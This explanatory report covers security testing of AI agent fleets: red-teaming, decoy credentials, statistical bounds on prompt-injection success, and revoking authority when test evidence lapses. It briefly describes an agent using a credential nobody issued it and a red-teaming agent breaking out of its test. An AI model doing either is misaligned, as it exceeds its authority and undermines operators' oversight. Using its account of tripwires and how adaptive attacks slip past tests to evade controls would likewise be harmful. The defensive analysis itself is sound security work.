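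The Five Eyes agencies recommend regular penetration tests and red-team exercises (in which staff or contractors play the attacker) aimed specifically at agents' behaviour. They also tell organisations to test their procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent. Narasimha's containment step is a single rehearsed action that revokes the agent's identity, cuts off its network access and ends its sessions at the gateway.

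Testers can check other boundaries by starting elsewhere. If they start with the analysis program, they may find that it can do more than read logs and suspend agents. If they start inside a build, they may find a way to the signing key. The company could rotate the starting point through the four groups of identities, using each once every two years.

### Decoy credentials

A **decoy credential** looks real but belongs to an identity that no program or employee has any reason to use. The company leaves it where an intruder might look, such as a settings file in a runtime, and any attempt to use it raises an alarm. The identity should have no permissions, so that an intruder who finds the credential can't use it to access anything.

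Decoys produce few false alarms because normal work does not involve them. In the earlier example, normal work often looked suspicious, so only 7% of the monitor's stops were correct. A security scanner may occasionally try a decoy, and so may a well-meaning agent that searches for another credential after its own request fails. The agent's attempt still deserves an investigation, since an agent that uses a credential nobody gave it is exceeding its authority.

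How often a decoy catches an intruder depends on what else the intruder finds. If a runtime contains four real credentials and one decoy, an intruder who tries three of the five at random has a 60% chance of trying the decoy. An intruder who already has the access they want may not try any of the credentials. Someone who knows how the company makes its decoys can avoid them, so only a few people should have the list of decoys.

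If a decoy credential triggers no alarm, there may be no intruder, or the alarm may be broken. The company should use each decoy on a schedule and check that the service refuses it, that the alarm reaches an engineer, and that the alarm identifies where the company left the credential.

### OpenAI's testing plan

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI published a plan that combines several of these methods. The company is redesigning its research environments on the assumption that any single workload, service or machine could be compromised, including through a previously unknown flaw.

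OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to regularly test whether the security properties of those environments hold. The tests will look for weaknesses in software, supporting services and settings, so the company doesn't rely only on tests of individual systems. Existing security and red teams are making the first assessments, and the company is working towards continuous red teaming by agents. It is also adding "deception-based tripwires" and automated probers, which regularly check whether controls work as intended.

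The plan gives no test results, targets or schedule, so it shows which methods OpenAI has chosen but not how well they perform. Automated testers could cover far more of a large system than a twice-yearly exercise, and could run again after every change. But an agent that searches for weaknesses may find one that lets it act outside the test. The repair company should give such an agent its own identity, run it on an isolated copy of the system, and place the control that stops it outside the agent's runtime.

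### What 300 failed attacks show

A fixed access rule usually produces the same result each time, so sending one forbidden request 300 times reveals little more than sending it once. Repetition is more useful when several servers share the work. If one of 20 servers has old rules and each request goes to a random server, a single request has only a 5% chance of finding the fault. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 requests, while testing every server directly takes only 20.

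Attempts to mislead a model are different, because the same text may work on one occasion and fail on the next. Suppose testers give agent 047 a series of 300 hostile bug reports and none succeeds. If each report has the same probability p of success, independently of the others, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

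With no successes in 300 trials, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1% per trial. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such series would end without a success. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound. A single success would raise it to about 1.6%.

An attack success rate of 1% would be high for a fleet. If each of the 200 repair agents read one hostile text, the chance of at least one successful attack would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. At the rate of 0.5% assumed earlier, 300 trials would produce no successful attacks 22% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the fleet's chance of at least one successful attack is below 1%, testers would need about 60,000 trials without one.

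The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 reports are 30 ideas with ten slight variations each, and the variations of each idea always succeed or fail together, the testers have run only 30 independent trials, and the bound rises to 9.5%.

Attackers who adapt are a more serious problem for this calculation. The bound describes the average success rate of texts like those in the test, but an attacker looks for the text that works best. Suppose one text in 1,000 misleads the agent every time and the rest never do. The average success rate is 0.1%, and a test of 300 randomly chosen texts would miss the dangerous one 74% of the time. An attacker who finds that text can keep using it. Testers can imitate such an attacker more closely by letting skilled people or models revise their attacks after each failure, but the trials are then no longer independent, so the formula no longer applies.

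The bound also covers only the configuration tested. Changing the model, the prompt or the tools may raise or lower the success rate, and the 300 trials do not show which. The Five Eyes agencies warn that current evaluations of agents can be sensitive to small changes in meaning, vary between scenarios and capture real conditions only in part. They conclude that these gaps can make reliable validation nearly impossible. The warning applies much less to testing whether the repository server refuses a fixed request, which is a reason to rely on enforcement outside the model.

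### When test results go out of date

The company should store each test result with the date and everything the result depends on: the image hash, the model, the rule and gateway versions, and the issuer's settings. An engineer can then see, for example, that Monday's pass was for an image the installer replaced on Tuesday. Most companies would rerun the tests and let the agent keep its permissions in the meantime.

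Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes reducing an agent's authority when the evidence for it no longer holds. Evidence might be a test result, a security evaluation or a signed statement about the software. At time t, a piece of evidence e counts only if it meets two conditions:

usable(e, t) = valid(e, t) ∧ applicable(e, state at t)

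Evidence about an agent can remain valid but no longer apply to the agent's situation. In Shajari's main example, a company has tested a trading agent in ordinary markets, and then the market is severely disrupted. The system might respond by lowering the agent's trading limits, requiring a person's approval, or letting the agent only make recommendations. New evidence can restore the agent's authority, up to a ceiling set by its owner.

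In the repair fleet, write access to the payment repository could require that the agent's exact combination of image, model and access rules has recently passed the refusal tests. If agent 047's runtime switches models, the earlier pass no longer applies, and the agent has read-only access until the new combination passes.

A decision may also go out of date between approval and action. Shajari gives each state of an agent's authority a number, called an epoch. Suppose the system approves an order in epoch 41 and queues it. New evidence then lowers the agent's limit, which starts epoch 42. When the order reaches the enforcement point, it is rejected because its epoch no longer matches the current one. The agent can ask for a new decision under the current limit.

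This check can account only for changes the system has detected. If an outside provider replaces a model's weights without announcing it, the old test results still appear to apply. A change can also occur between the check and the moment the action takes effect, unless the system that owns the resource performs both as a single step.

The proposal would also create new ways to change agents' access. Anyone who can write a false test result can restore an agent's access, so the evidence store belongs with the administrative services. Anyone who can make the tests fail can reduce the access of all 200 agents, though the company could limit that damage by requiring recent evidence only for high-risk permissions, such as writing to payment code.

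Shajari tested a prototype with a simulated broker. The prototype reduced and restored authority as the evidence changed, ignored irrelevant changes, and rejected outdated actions at a local gateway. He describes this as evidence about one implementation in one field, and did not test the stronger guarantees that would need an outside provider's cooperation.

### What published frameworks have measured

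Published designs for controlling agents describe many more safeguards than measurements. Narasimha's Kubernetes framework, from October 2026, reports no attack success rates, delays or costs. It supports its claims with a table matching threats to controls and four imagined attacks. *KedgeFlow* counts events in its 12 tests, and Kodathala measured blocked calls and decision times for his gateway. In both cases, developers tested their own system on cases they chose, so the results show that the software can work as designed but are much weaker evidence of how it would withstand an outside attacker.

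To fill the gap, Narasimha proposes planting hostile instructions in a cluster's logs, tickets and tool descriptions, then measuring how often the attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agents still complete. Researchers would repeat the test with no controls, with prompt instructions only, with each layer by itself and with all layers together. They would also measure how much delay each check adds, how many approvals each incident requires and how long those approvals take.

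The repair company could run a small version on its own copy, replaying the same 300 hostile bug reports and 300 ordinary ones under each arrangement and recording every forbidden change and failed repair. If removing a layer changes neither total, the layer may be redundant, or the reports may never have tested it. Testing that layer directly with the others disabled would show which explanation is right.
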